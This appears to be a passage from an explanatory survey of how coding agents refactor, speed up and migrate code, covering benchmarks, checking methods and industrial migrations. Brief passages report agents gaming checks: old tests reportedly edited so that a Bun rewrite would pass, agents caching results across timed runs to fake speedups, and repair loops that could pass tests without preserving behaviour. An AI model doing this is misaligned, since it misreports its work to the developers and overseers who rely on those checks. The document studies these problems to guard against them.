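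### How people judged the same migrations

Two software-engineering researchers from outside the project tested the audit in SWE Refactor Bench by judging 156 attempts at six tasks without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 140 attempts (89.7 percent). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.795.

In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model rejected a migration that the human accepted. This made little difference to the results, because 12 of the 14 had failed a fixed check anyway. The model's strictness therefore kept at most two submissions from reaching the verifiers.

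For cmark, the human and the model agreed on 25 of 26 attempts. Five attempts passed every fixed check but failed the audit for being too close to the C original, and the human also rejected at least four of them. Because the human judges used the same questions as the model, their agreement shows that the model applied the questions much as a person would, but not that a literal translation should fail. The two researchers judged three tasks each, so only one person judged each attempt.

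Hong and colleagues say that 30 attempts preserved behaviour by skipping the migration, which is one of the benchmark's main results. But they count these five cmark attempts among the 30, and all five had rewritten the whole library in Rust.

### When a 99 percent result is useful

Requiring every check to pass makes sense for a library like zlib, which compresses data inside many other programs. Their developers expect to swap in the new version without changing anything. The team doing the migration can't ask all of them which behaviours they rely on, so even a rare difference could be a good reason not to release it.

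A migration that isn't ready to release can still save a developer a lot of work, but the percentage of checks passed doesn't show how much work is left. A score of 99 percent could mean 217 failed checks for Conduit, while it would mean one for GraphHopper, a route planner with 113 checks.

Many failures can also share a cause. In one of the CodeMeepo experiments, a model translated a Java library to Python one file at a time, without seeing its other translations. The result failed 271 tests, 243 of them because of a single naming mismatch.

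SWE Refactor Bench also hides its checks from the agent, whereas a team would normally run its own tests and send the failures back to the agent. Habibi and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 5, reporting test failures without showing it the tests. The system moved four small Java libraries to Python, and the translated code passed 1,166 of 1,180 tests. One library passed 380 of 381, which would score zero in SWE Refactor Bench but in practice would leave a developer with one failed test to investigate.

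The same approach has worked on a much larger project. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising agents as they moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and later to zero. Critics quoted in heise's *AI Porting* complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, so a team should check edits to its tests as well as the final result.

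Simply asking an agent to keep working may not help. Feng and colleagues gave partial credit for how closely a JAX program's results matched the PyTorch original, because small rounding differences make an exact match unrealistic. A program that still needed PyTorch scored zero. The best standard agent, Claude Opus 5 in the OpenCode harness, scored 0.676 out of 1, compared with 0.980 for the researchers' own solutions. One more round of work made 22 of the 63 migrations worse and lowered the agent's score to 0.628. After a second extra round, the score was about 0.60.

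The researchers then used a harness that ran the old and new programs side by side and reported the differences to the agent. This second round, with the same model and OpenCode, raised the score from 0.632 to 0.706, and only two migrations got worse. An agent seems much more likely to finish a nearly complete migration if it is shown exactly what is still wrong.

For an internal tool with a few known users, a team might reasonably accept a small difference, such as an address that no longer gains a `#/`. The team would first need to know what the difference is and who relies on the old behaviour. None of these studies measured how long developers take to finish a migration that is 99 percent correct, so the amount of work it saves is unknown.

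## Rewriting code to make it faster

Developers sometimes restructure working code because it runs too slowly or uses too much computing power. Performance refactoring combines the usual mechanical requirement of preserving behaviour with an investigation, because someone has to find out where the program spends its time. (Definitions that count timing as observable behaviour would exclude this kind of work, but users rarely object to getting the same answer sooner.)

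*SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark of slow tasks in real projects, describes how expert engineers make code faster. They find the bottleneck, edit the code, time it again and run the relevant tests. A profiler, which records how much time a program spends in each function, helps them find the bottleneck.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that improving one part of a system can only help as much as that part is used. If a part takes a share p of the running time, and a change makes it s times faster, then the whole program speeds up by

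speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a monthly invoicing job takes 100 seconds, 90 of them reading orders from a database and 10 running `invoice_total`. Making `invoice_total` 100 times faster cuts the job to 90.1 seconds, a speedup of 1.11. Doubling the speed of the database reads cuts it to 55 seconds, a speedup of 1.82. An agent that reads the code without running it could easily choose to optimize `invoice_total`, because the code doesn't show how long each part takes.

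An agent can optimise code that the program never runs. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote a matrix multiplication function in HPL, a program for testing supercomputers. The agent then compared the compiled programs from before and after the change and found them identical, because HPL was calling a different multiplication function.

### The three gates of FrontierRefactor

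Most refactoring benchmarks don't measure speed. The *FrontierRefactor* benchmark (Wang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) tested six coding agents on 60 tasks that range from a single function to a whole repository. In half the tasks, the agent speeds up the code in its original language. In the other half, it rewrites Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code in Rust or Go. Each agent attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

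The researchers started with 184 candidate tasks and dropped 78 in which the target code took less than half the program's running time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast replacement for such code couldn't double the program's speed.

A submission has to pass three gates in order:

1. **Permitted changes.** The agent can't use unapproved libraries, interfere with the timer or save results from one timed run for the next.
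2. **Behaviour.** The new code must match the original on every hidden check, including errors and exit codes. As in SWE Refactor Bench, one mismatch is a failure.
3. **Measured speed.** The new code must be faster on every timing workload, by more than the measurement noise.

The third gate needs a margin because a program's running time varies slightly from run to run. The researchers timed each original program against itself 50 times and found that apparent speedups of about 7 percent could arise by chance. They also judge each submission by its worst workload, so code fails if it runs twice as fast on two workloads but no faster on a third.

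All 1,080 submissions passed the first gate, and 774 passed the second. Only 329 passed all three, so more than half of the programs that still worked correctly had no confirmed speedup. Of those 445 programs, 237 had a gain too small to distinguish from noise, and 208 were slower on at least one workload.

Wang and colleagues call those 208 cases active regressions, a term that is probably too strong. They count an edit as slower if its result on the worst workload is below 1.0, with no allowance for noise. If measurement errors are equally likely in both directions, an edit with no effect on speed would fall below 1.0 on at least one of three workloads about seven times in eight. Some of the slowdowns were certainly real, though. One agent made a dictionary lookup in TypeScript run at less than half its original speed, and another made a C++ image parser about 30 times slower.

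### Editing in place and changing language

The table shows the share of runs that preserved behaviour and the share that passed all three gates. Sizes are median lines of code.

| Size of the task | In place: same behaviour | In place: all gates | New language: same behaviour | New language: all gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel (48 lines) | 79.6% | 8.0% | 64.2% | 43.2% |
| Module (186) | 87.5% | 18.8% | 65.0% | 49.4% |
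| Package (1,420) | 86.5% | 16.7% | 32.6% | 23.6% |
| Repository (14,280) | 95.4% | 32.4% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| All tasks | 86.5% | 17.8% | 57.0% | 43.1% |

Agents that edited in place kept most of the original code, so they usually preserved its behaviour. But they met the full standard in only 17.8 percent of runs.

When agents rewrote code in another language, by contrast, correctness was harder to achieve than speed. Rust and Go compile to machine code before the program runs, which avoids much of the overhead of a language like Python. About three quarters of the correct rewrites were measurably faster, often even though the agent had not timed anything. Correct rewrites were difficult because languages differ in small ways. For example, Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, while Rust's usual number types have a fixed size, so a direct translation can fail on very large values.

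The difficulty of a rewrite doesn't depend on the size of the code alone. The share of rewrites that behaved correctly fell from 65.0 percent on modules to 32.6 percent on packages, then rose to 74.1 percent on repositories, though the repository figure comes from only three tasks.

Wang and colleagues blame the poor in-place results on agents' failure to find the bottleneck, but this can't be the whole explanation. Agents did worst on kernels, where there is little to search because the target code has fewer than 100 lines and takes nearly all of the running time. To speed up a kernel, the agent needs a better algorithm or a good understanding of how the compiler and processor handle the code. Such improvements were possible, since human experts' reference solutions passed every task, with an average speedup of 1.84.

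An agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sped up a C++ sorting program called RavioliSort by replacing a loop with a calculation. The loop evened out neighbouring numbers one unit at a time, so a pair 1,000 apart took 500 steps. The calculation does this in one step. Together with the agent's other changes, this made the program 1.36 times faster.

### Success and cost by agent

The OpenAI models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. The last two columns show the average cost per attempt, first as the researchers reported it and then adjusted to official prices.

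| Model | Passed all gates | Passed in all three attempts | Reported cost | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.0% | 31.7% | $0.50 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.4% | 16.7% | $18.57 | about $6.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.6% | 16.7% | $2.11 | about $1.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.1% | 13.3% | $1.55 | about $1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.1% | 6.7% | $0.61 | about $7.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.6% | 13.3% | $1.36 | about $2.20 |

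The reported costs are unreliable because the researchers used the wrong prices. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens, but the researchers used $0.80. They used $15 for Opus 5, which costs $5. Their errors for OpenAI's models were smaller. They used $12.50 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists at $10, and $2.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI lists at $4. Correcting the prices moves Fable 5 from the second-cheapest model to the most expensive. The researchers didn't state the DeepSeek prices they used, so DeepSeek's cost can't be adjusted this way.

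DeepSeek's lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance, but DeepSeek was much more consistent. Fable 5 succeeded at least once on 28 of the 60 tasks, but all three times on only 4. A developer who gets faster code from an agent like this once can't count on getting it again on the next attempt.

### Misleading measurements

When GPT-6 Astra tried to speed up a Go program for processing YAML files, its own measurement was misleading. The agent made a test file with 10,000 keys and cut the time to process it from 1.54 seconds to between 15 and 20 milliseconds. The program passed every behaviour check, and the agent submitted its work. But on the benchmark's more realistic workloads, the program was only 1.146 times faster, just below the required 1.157. The agent had made one operation roughly 100 times faster, but real jobs spent most of their time on other work, such as reading files.

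Across all 1,080 runs, agents that used a timing command succeeded 32.1 percent of the time, compared with 28.3 percent for those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But runs with ten or more repeated benchmark cycles succeeded 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for the rest.

The agents chose for themselves when to repeat the measurements, so the repetition may not have caused the success. DeepSeek, the most successful model, used repeated cycles in 70.6 percent of its runs, so some of the difference may come from the model's other strengths. The type of task also matters. Of the 128 successful runs with no timing, 112 were rewrites in another language, where the new language itself often brings a speedup. Simple timing could therefore help with in-place edits despite its weak overall result.

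Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 480 runs by five agents, one of which also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Of the runs with no timing or profiling, 11.5 percent produced a correct program at least 1.25 times faster, compared with 37.1 percent of runs with timing but no profiling. After adjusting for the task and the model, however, timing was associated with only 4.4 percentage points more running time saved. The margin of error ran from 4 points less to almost 13 points more, so the true effect could be zero.

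### Giving agents timing feedback

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of feedback separately from the habits of good agents. They gave GPT-6 Astra three rounds on each of 25 tasks and told it the measured speedup after each round. The number of successful tasks rose from 4 (16 percent) to 10 (40 percent). The feedback and the final score used different workloads, so the agent couldn't simply tune its code to the test.

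Much of that gain may have come from having more attempts. When the researchers asked the agent to try again without telling it how fast its code ran, the number of successful tasks still rose from 4 to 8. Timing feedback added only two more, which is too few to rule out chance. When the agent was also given information about measurement noise, it reached only 7. The paper's conclusion that timing feedback "directly resolves" the problem is much stronger than this evidence supports. Raising the reasoning effort of Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 25 tasks brought no steady improvement either, even though they used up to 14 times as many reasoning tokens.

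*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that feedback works, especially when it includes a profiler. After each submission, the system rebuilds, tests and times the program, then sends the agent a short summary of where the time now goes. The agent can submit up to five versions, and the system keeps the fastest correct one. The researchers used GPT-5.1, an older model, on GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite, two sets of about 100 tasks each from real projects that human experts had sped up. The table shows how often the agent produced a correct program with at least 95 percent of the expert's speedup, after the researchers removed cases of cheating.

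| Feedback after each submission | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Timing and profiler | 34.4% | 57% |
| Timing, profiler and tests | 39.2% | 74% |

The same model in OpenHands, without PerfAgent's feedback loop, scored 19.6 percent on GSO and 26 percent on SWE-fficiency-Lite. More attempts can't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers ran OpenHands five times and used the hidden tests to pick the best result, it reached 26.5 and 68 percent, at more than twice the cost of PerfAgent. Telling the agent how to use a profiler wasn't enough either. With those instructions in the prompt but no feedback loop, it scored 16.7 and 44 percent.

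Profiling helped the agent speed up a text-replacement function in numpy. The agent's first two versions ran 1.40 and 2.36 times as fast as the original. The profiler showed that the program was still creating a separate object for every item, which small changes to the existing code couldn't avoid. The agent then wrote a dedicated function in C, which ran 5.56 times as fast as the original and later 5.87 times. OpenHands had stopped after its first modest improvement.

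Timing feedback can also encourage cheating. In an early trial with timing feedback alone, 18 of the agent's fast programs on SWE-fficiency-Lite were cheats. Most saved the answer from the first run and returned it on later runs, which lowered the average time. When Deng and colleagues timed only the first run, the number of cheats fell to 3.

Even a genuine speedup may not carry over to another computer. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the human experts' solutions on four types of cloud machine. Only 39 of the 102 GSO solutions met the benchmark's own standard every time. Build settings also affect speed. Liu and colleagues ran one unchanged version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, under four combinations of settings, and its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the original setup.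 A team should therefore time the new code on the machines and with the settings it will use.

Newer agents do well when they have time to experiment. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues gave each of 16 agents up to eight hours on each of 32 scientific programs, with a test they could run repeatedly to check correctness and speed. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, and 346 of those were at least 1.25 times faster. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, reaching that speedup on every program and cutting running time by an average of 67.4 percent. The tasks and models differ from those in FrontierRefactor, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the repeated testing helped.

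Google leaves less of the investigation to the model. *ECO*, by Lin, Maas and colleagues, describes a system that uses profiling data from the company's data centres to find code that uses a lot of computing resources, then searches it for known kinds of inefficiency. A language model edits the code, and the system tests and reviews the edit and monitors it after release. By July 2026, ECO had made more than 6,400 changes covering over 25,000 lines, or about four lines per change. Google had to undo only 0.5 percent of the changes, and they saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores.

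## Checking that behaviour has not changed

Before merging a refactoring, a developer needs evidence that the program still does what it did. The easiest check is to compile it, and the next easiest is to run the project's existing tests. With more effort, the developer can write tests that record the old behaviour before anyone edits the code, or compare both versions on thousands of generated inputs. The strongest check, and usually the most laborious, is a mathematical proof that the two versions behave the same.

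### Compilation and existing tests

A compiler checks that code follows the rules of its language. In Java, for example, every name must refer to something and the types must match. These checks caught 82 percent of the faulty editor refactorings mentioned earlier. The rest compiled but changed the program's behaviour.

*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* describes one of these. The original program read the first item of an array only if a condition was true. IntelliJ IDEA's Extract Method moved the `if` statement into a new method and passed the item in as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it calls a method, so the new program always read the first item. It crashed because the array was empty.

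Compilation is a weaker test in Python, which checks little more than syntax before running a program, so the faulty version of `invoice_total` still compiles.

Tests can catch such errors, but only with the right inputs. Even a test of a member's order could miss the lost discount. For goods worth exactly 50, the original code charges a member 45 plus 5 for shipping, while the faulty version charges 50 with free shipping, so both totals are 50.

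Many test suites don't run the refactored code. In *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing*, Rachatasumrit and Kim (2012) studied successive releases of three Java projects and found that existing tests covered only 22 percent of the refactored methods and fields. That figure is old and comes from a small sample, but developers can measure their own tests' coverage before they start refactoring.

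### Recording the old behaviour first

If the existing tests cover too little of the code, a developer can write characterization tests, which take their expected results from the old program. For example, the old `invoice_total([60, 40], True)` returns 90, so the test expects 90. These tests record what a program does rather than what it should do, and *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) warns that they can preserve bugs. That is usually acceptable in a refactoring, because the team can fix the bugs in a separate change.

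Language models make these tests much quicker to write. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (Smolić, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial web application of about 19,000 lines that had no consistent tests. Models wrote 382 tests in hours and then restructured the application. During the restructuring, they were not allowed to edit the test files, except in rare cases such as a renamed variable, so that they could not make a failing test pass by changing the test.

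Nearly 40 percent of the unit tests that the models wrote without further guidance ran the code but did little to check it. The researchers found these tests with mutation testing, which puts small deliberate errors into a program and checks whether any test fails. In `invoice_total`, for instance, a mutation might change `>= 50` to `> 50`. A test with an order of 100 would still pass, but one with a non-member's order of exactly 50 would fail because the customer would now pay for shipping.

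After the researchers had dealt with the ineffective tests, the suite covered 78 percent of the branches in the modules they targeted. (A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision such as an `if`.) The models could have changed the other 22 percent without causing a test to fail.

It matters that the tests come from the old code. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), models wrote tests for original programs and for versions restructured without changing their behaviour. The tests for the restructured versions passed about 10 percentage points less often. Small edits that did change behaviour often had little effect on the tests the models wrote.

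Another approach is to aim tests at the edit. *Testora* (2025) gives a model the differences between the two versions and asks for usage examples that would expose a change in behaviour. *SemaDiff* (2026), which also relies on generated tests, could decide whether behaviour had changed in about 76 percent of 183 real refactoring commits.

### Running both versions on generated inputs

Differential testing runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Nobody has to write down the expected answers, so the programs can be tested on thousands of inputs generated by a program called a fuzzer.

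*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool that does this for Python and Java. Random data would be useless for many programs, such as a binary search, which needs a sorted list. The tool therefore has a language model write a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs, then tests the generator on 100 random samples. The fuzzer varies the bytes, favouring inputs that reach new parts of either program. By default it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds.

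Any difference it finds is real, because the tool has run both programs and seen different results. But finding none doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent. Suppose a difference appears on one input in 1,000. The chance that 1,000 random inputs all miss it is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. Steering the fuzzer towards new code improves the odds, but not always by much. A fuzzer could easily reach both sides of the shipping rule in `invoice_total` without ever producing a total of exactly 50.

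The tool also compares only returned values and printed output, so it would miss changes to global variables or to files the program writes. It needs code that can run by itself, so a function that uses a live database would first need a stand-in for it.

A developer could instead ask a language model whether two versions behave the same way. Dristi and Dwyer tried this on pairs of separately written solutions to the same problem. Three models identified 51, 75 and 82 percent of the pairs that existing tests had shown to differ, compared with 92 percent for the fuzzer.

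GPT-5.4 did better on the faulty editor refactorings, judging 93.8 percent of them correctly. However, that test contained no correct refactorings, so it doesn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm. Answering "does not compile" every time would have scored 82 percent.

### How often tests missed a behaviour change

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used an earlier form of this method to check refactorings by six models. They took 364 small Python programs from three collections of programming exercises and asked each model to simplify every program and, separately, to make it faster. Of the 4,368 resulting refactorings, they discarded 830 that timed out or failed to compile and ran the other 3,538 on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each.

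| Collection | Tests per exercise | Refactorings checked | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour but passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 |
| Total | – | 3,538 | 933 | 202 |

The models changed the program's behaviour in 933 of 3,538 refactorings (26.4 percent). The existing tests missed 202 of those 933 (21.7 percent), so 5.7 percent of all refactorings changed behaviour without the tests detecting it.

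A developer whose tests have just passed needs to know what share of passing refactorings are wrong. If the 2,605 refactorings with no detected difference all passed their tests, then 2,807 passed in total, and 202 of those, about 7 percent, had changed behaviour.

More tests didn't help much. APPS has seven times as many tests per exercise as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the faulty refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code.

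The 26.4 percent figure is weak evidence about current models. The best of the six, GPT-4o, changed behaviour in 18.6 percent of its refactorings, and it is now several generations old. The figure also excludes the 830 discarded attempts, many of which may have been failures too. In addition, the prompt let a model return a program unchanged if it couldn't improve it safely, and an unchanged program counts as equivalent. The share of behaviour changes that the tests missed may apply better to current models, since it depends more on the tests than on the models, although newer models may make subtler mistakes.

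### Proof and its limits

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to try. The proof for the corrected version of `invoice_total` is short. `apply_discount` returns 0.9 times the total for a member and the unchanged total for anyone else. The original lines leave the same values in `total`, and the rest of the function is the same, so both versions return the same result for any order.

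No general procedure can do this for all programs. Consider these two functions, where `mystery` stands for any code that has no visible effects and raises no errors:

```python
def first():
    mystery()
    return 0

def second():
    return 0
```

The two functions behave the same if `mystery` finishes and differently if it runs forever. A procedure that could decide whether any two programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in every case. An equivalence checker can still settle many pairs of programs, but for some pairs it must give up, run forever or risk a wrong answer.

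The practical obstacle to formally proving equivalence is usually the effort required. Dristi and Dwyer write that such proofs don't scale, and someone must first describe precisely what the program and everything it depends on will do. A proof that two versions return the same values also doesn't cover timing or files unless the statement being proved includes them.

Language models can now write proofs for a computer to check, which reduces the work of proving code correct. But a team that has proved its old code correct may have to repair the proof after refactoring. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested proofs about short programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs failed after a refactoring that preserved behaviour, because they depended on how the code was written. Many of the failed proofs needed only one name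 changed.

### Repairing a refactoring until its tests pass

When a check fails, the error can help a model fix its own work. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) tested this on 10 Java projects, with 1,000 pairs of methods and tests from each. StarCoder2, an older open model, produced the refactorings. The researchers chose it because its training data is public, which let them exclude projects it had been trained on.

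They examined 300 failed refactorings by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the context or invented code | 24.3% |
| Renamed something wrongly or inconsistently | 15.3% |
| Added functionality or variables | 13.7% |
| Left the code incomplete | 11.3% |
| Made a syntax or structural error | 9.7% |
| Missed an edge case | 9.0% |
| Used the wrong type | 8.7% |
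| Used a variable outside its scope | 8.0% |

Missed edge cases may be more common than the table shows. A syntax error makes every test fail, but a missed edge case shows up only if a test covers it.

RefactorAssist begins with simple repairs that need no model, such as restoring a deleted import or adding a missing bracket. If the tests still fail, it gives GPT-4o the error messages and a comparison of the old and new code. GPT-4o explains the likely cause and suggests a fix, and StarCoder2 rewrites the file. RefactorAssist then compiles the file and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the tests pass or after ten rounds.

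| Stage | Median pass rate across projects | Pass rate of all refactorings |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| After simple repairs | 74.4% | 80.3% |
| After the repair loop, best setup | – | 94.2% |

Cordeiro and colleagues highlight the rise from 66.1 to 74.4 and then 94.2 percent, but the first two figures are medians and the last is an overall rate. Measured by the overall rate, the simple repairs added about 12 points and the loop added about 14.

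With GPT-4o's explanations, the loop repaired 70.8 percent of the remaining failures, compared with 39.7 percent when StarCoder2 received only the error messages and the code comparison. GPT-4o is a stronger model, and its explanations named specific methods and variables, so some of the gain probably comes from GPT-4o's ability rather than StarCoder2's use of feedback.

A bigger concern is that the same tests guided the repairs and scored them. Suppose the only failing test for `invoice_total` is the member's order of 60 and 40, which should come to 90. A model could make it pass by subtracting 10 from every member's total, but a member buying goods worth 200 would then pay 190 instead of 180. A model could also pass the tests by putting the old code back.

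The study doesn't show how often this happened, so the 94.2 percent is a rate of passing tests and may overstate how often behaviour was preserved. In their survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using tests as feedback and keeping the final evaluation independent. A team can keep the final evaluation independent by holding back some tests until the loop has finished, or by running a fuzzer on the final version.

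### How many errors survive a large change

Even a good check leaves errors behind when there are enough edits. Suppose a refactoring has n edits, each edit is wrong with probability p, and the checks catch a share d of the errors. An edit then leaves an undetected error with probability p(1 − d). If the edits are independent, the chance that no error survives is

(1 − p(1 − d))^n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes 500 edits with an error rate of 5 percent, and that checks catch 90 percent of the errors. On average, the model makes 25 errors and 2.5 of them survive. The chance that none survives is 0.995^500, or about 8 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the checks would have to catch about 99.8 percent of errors.

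Errors in real edits are unlikely to be independent. If a model gets a function's behaviour wrong in one edit, it will probably make the same mistake wherever the function appears, and a test that misses the mistake in one place may miss it everywhere. Suppose the 500 edits fall into 50 groups of ten, and the edits in each group are either all correct or all wrong and undetected. The expected number of surviving errors is still 2.5, but the chance of having none rises from 8 to 78 percent. In the other 22 percent of cases, at least ten errors survive.

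A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first, whereas two independent checks that each catch 90 percent of errors would together catch 99 percent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which models reviewed functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, every time. For bugs that took knowledge of a particular business to recognise, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function calculated interest rates with the wrong method of interpolation, and all five reviews missed the bug and raised the same unrelated concern about sorting, so running the same review again would probably not have helped.

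### What human reviewers catch

A reviewer who knows the product can notice things that no test covers, such as an export format that one customer depends on. Reviewers can also judge whether the new code is easier to understand, which none of the other checks measures. But reviewers miss many bugs, even in small changes.

In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed five short Java files with two planted bugs. Only 26 found both bugs, and 30 found neither. One bug resembled an error at the boundary of the shipping rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code left out level 2. When that file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. The position of the other bug made no clear difference.

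Each file had 44 to 63 lines, so the whole review was far smaller than a typical refactoring in *CodeTaste*. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), Google tells its engineers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large.

Reviewers seem to give each file less attention when a change is large. Rahman, Codabux and Roy analysed 330,343 pull requests in *Does Order Matter?* (2026) and found that each additional file lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, the odds of a comment on any one file are about 84 percent lower in a 25-file pull request than in a five-file one. This is only indirect evidence that reviewers miss more in large changes, because a reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it.

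The study's evidence on bugs is weaker. Files were least likely to need a bug fix in their next change when the pull request contained around ten files, and more likely when it was very small or very large. But the researchers linked 57 percent of all the files to a later bug fix, and many of those bugs may have had nothing to do with the change under review.

The evidence that splitting a large change into smaller ones helps reviewers is mixed. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes an experiment with 28 developers in which splitting a change led to fewer false reports of problems but didn't increase the number of bugs found. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

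None of these studies tested whether reviewers could find a behaviour change hidden in a large refactoring. Reviewers can compare the new code with a working original, which should help. But line-by-line review tools don't match moved code with its original, so a changed `>=` is easy to overlook.

Reviewers can focus on what automatic checks can't verify, such as unusual edits that a codemod couldn't make and any changes to the tests.

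## How companies run large migrations with models

When a company migrates a large codebase, the new code has to pass its tests, and the teams that own the code have to review and deploy each change, usually alongside other work. Some of the most detailed accounts of this process come from Google.

Google's advertising business gives users, merchants and campaigns numeric IDs. It originally stored many of them as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and as the business grew, it expected to run out. IDs past the limit would wrap around to negative values, which could cause outages. Storing the IDs in 64 bits solves the problem, but tens of thousands of places in the code use them. The change isn't quite a refactoring, because the program must now accept numbers it couldn't handle before.

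Some necessary edits are hard to spot. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, give the example of a toy shop whose program reads the highest bit of a toy's ID to tell when the toy was made. The program reads that bit by shifting a 32-bit ID 31 places. When the ID is widened to 64 bits, the shift has to be 63, but the old line still compiles. Developers had once migrated a single ID by hand, searching the code for its name, which took about two years.

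### Google's migration pipeline

For later migrations, Google built a system that ran every night until it had no places left to process:

1. A code index called Kythe finds every reference to the ID, then every reference to those references, up to five steps away. The list deliberately includes places that may not need changing, so that it misses as few as possible.
2. Rules sort the list. For example, a test that uses a small ID needs a larger one, while a line that only defines a class needs no change. Developers examine the places that the rules can't classify.
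3. A version of Google's Gemini model, trained further on the company's own code, edits the files. It receives a whole file, the lines that probably need changing and a short instruction in English. The system makes three attempts per file and picks at random from those that succeed.
4. The system checks each edit, starting with the cheapest checks. It rejects edits that change only the spacing or that don't parse. It then asks the model whether the change was necessary, builds the code and runs the tests.
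5. A developer reads the result, corrects it and edits by hand any file on which the model failed. The work goes out as many separate changes, and the owners of each part of the code review theirs.

Three developers used the system to migrate 39 IDs in twelve months. They submitted 595 code changes, which went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. The model wrote 36 percent of the changes with no human edits. Developers revised the model's version in another 38 percent and wrote the remaining 26 percent themselves.

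Ziftci and colleagues also count 93,574 edits, meaning characters added, removed or replaced, and attribute 69 percent of them to the model. This isn't the model's share of the final code, because the count includes changes that were later undone. If the model added ten unnecessary characters and a developer deleted them, each would have made ten edits. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, put the AI-written share of the ID migration at 80 percent, but add that a person usually had to undo some of the model's changes.

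Many failures occurred because a file was too long for the model, the model only reformatted the code or added comments, or it had limited ability in Dart, one of the languages involved. Some tests were already failing for unrelated reasons, so even a correct edit couldn't pass until the code's owners fixed those tests.

### Moving tests to a new framework

Google used the same tools to move 5,359 test files from JUnit 3, an old Java testing framework, to JUnit 4. The migration took three months, and about 87 percent of the model's code was committed unchanged.

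Airbnb had a similar job with about 3,500 test files for parts of its web pages. The files used a framework called Enzyme, and the company wanted to switch them to React Testing Library, which tests the page as a user would see it. The two work so differently that engineers couldn't simply swap one set of commands for another.

In the migration described in Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, a model rewrote each test file, then fixed any failures, then fixed style and type errors. If a step failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. The first full run completed 75 percent of the files in four hours. Engineers then picked five to ten files that had failed in the same way, adjusted the prompts or scripts, and reran the remaining files. After four days of repeating this process, 97 percent of the files were done.

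By then, the system had retried many of the remaining files 50 to 100 times. Engineers finished these files by hand in about a week, starting from the model's failed attempts. Covey-Brandt found that retrying and giving the model the right related files, sometimes as many as 50, mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

Test migrations are hard to check because engineers normally rely on the tests themselves to check a migration. A new test can pass because it checks less than the old one did, and Airbnb's preserving its overall test coverage doesn't rule this out. Salesforce did somewhat more when it moved 57,000 unit tests from the xUnit framework to Jest. Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari describe how the team ran the old and new tests and passed difficult cases to people. Even then, both versions of a test can pass on working code while only the old one would catch a bug, a difference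 that mutation testing would reveal.

### Upgrades with and without a model

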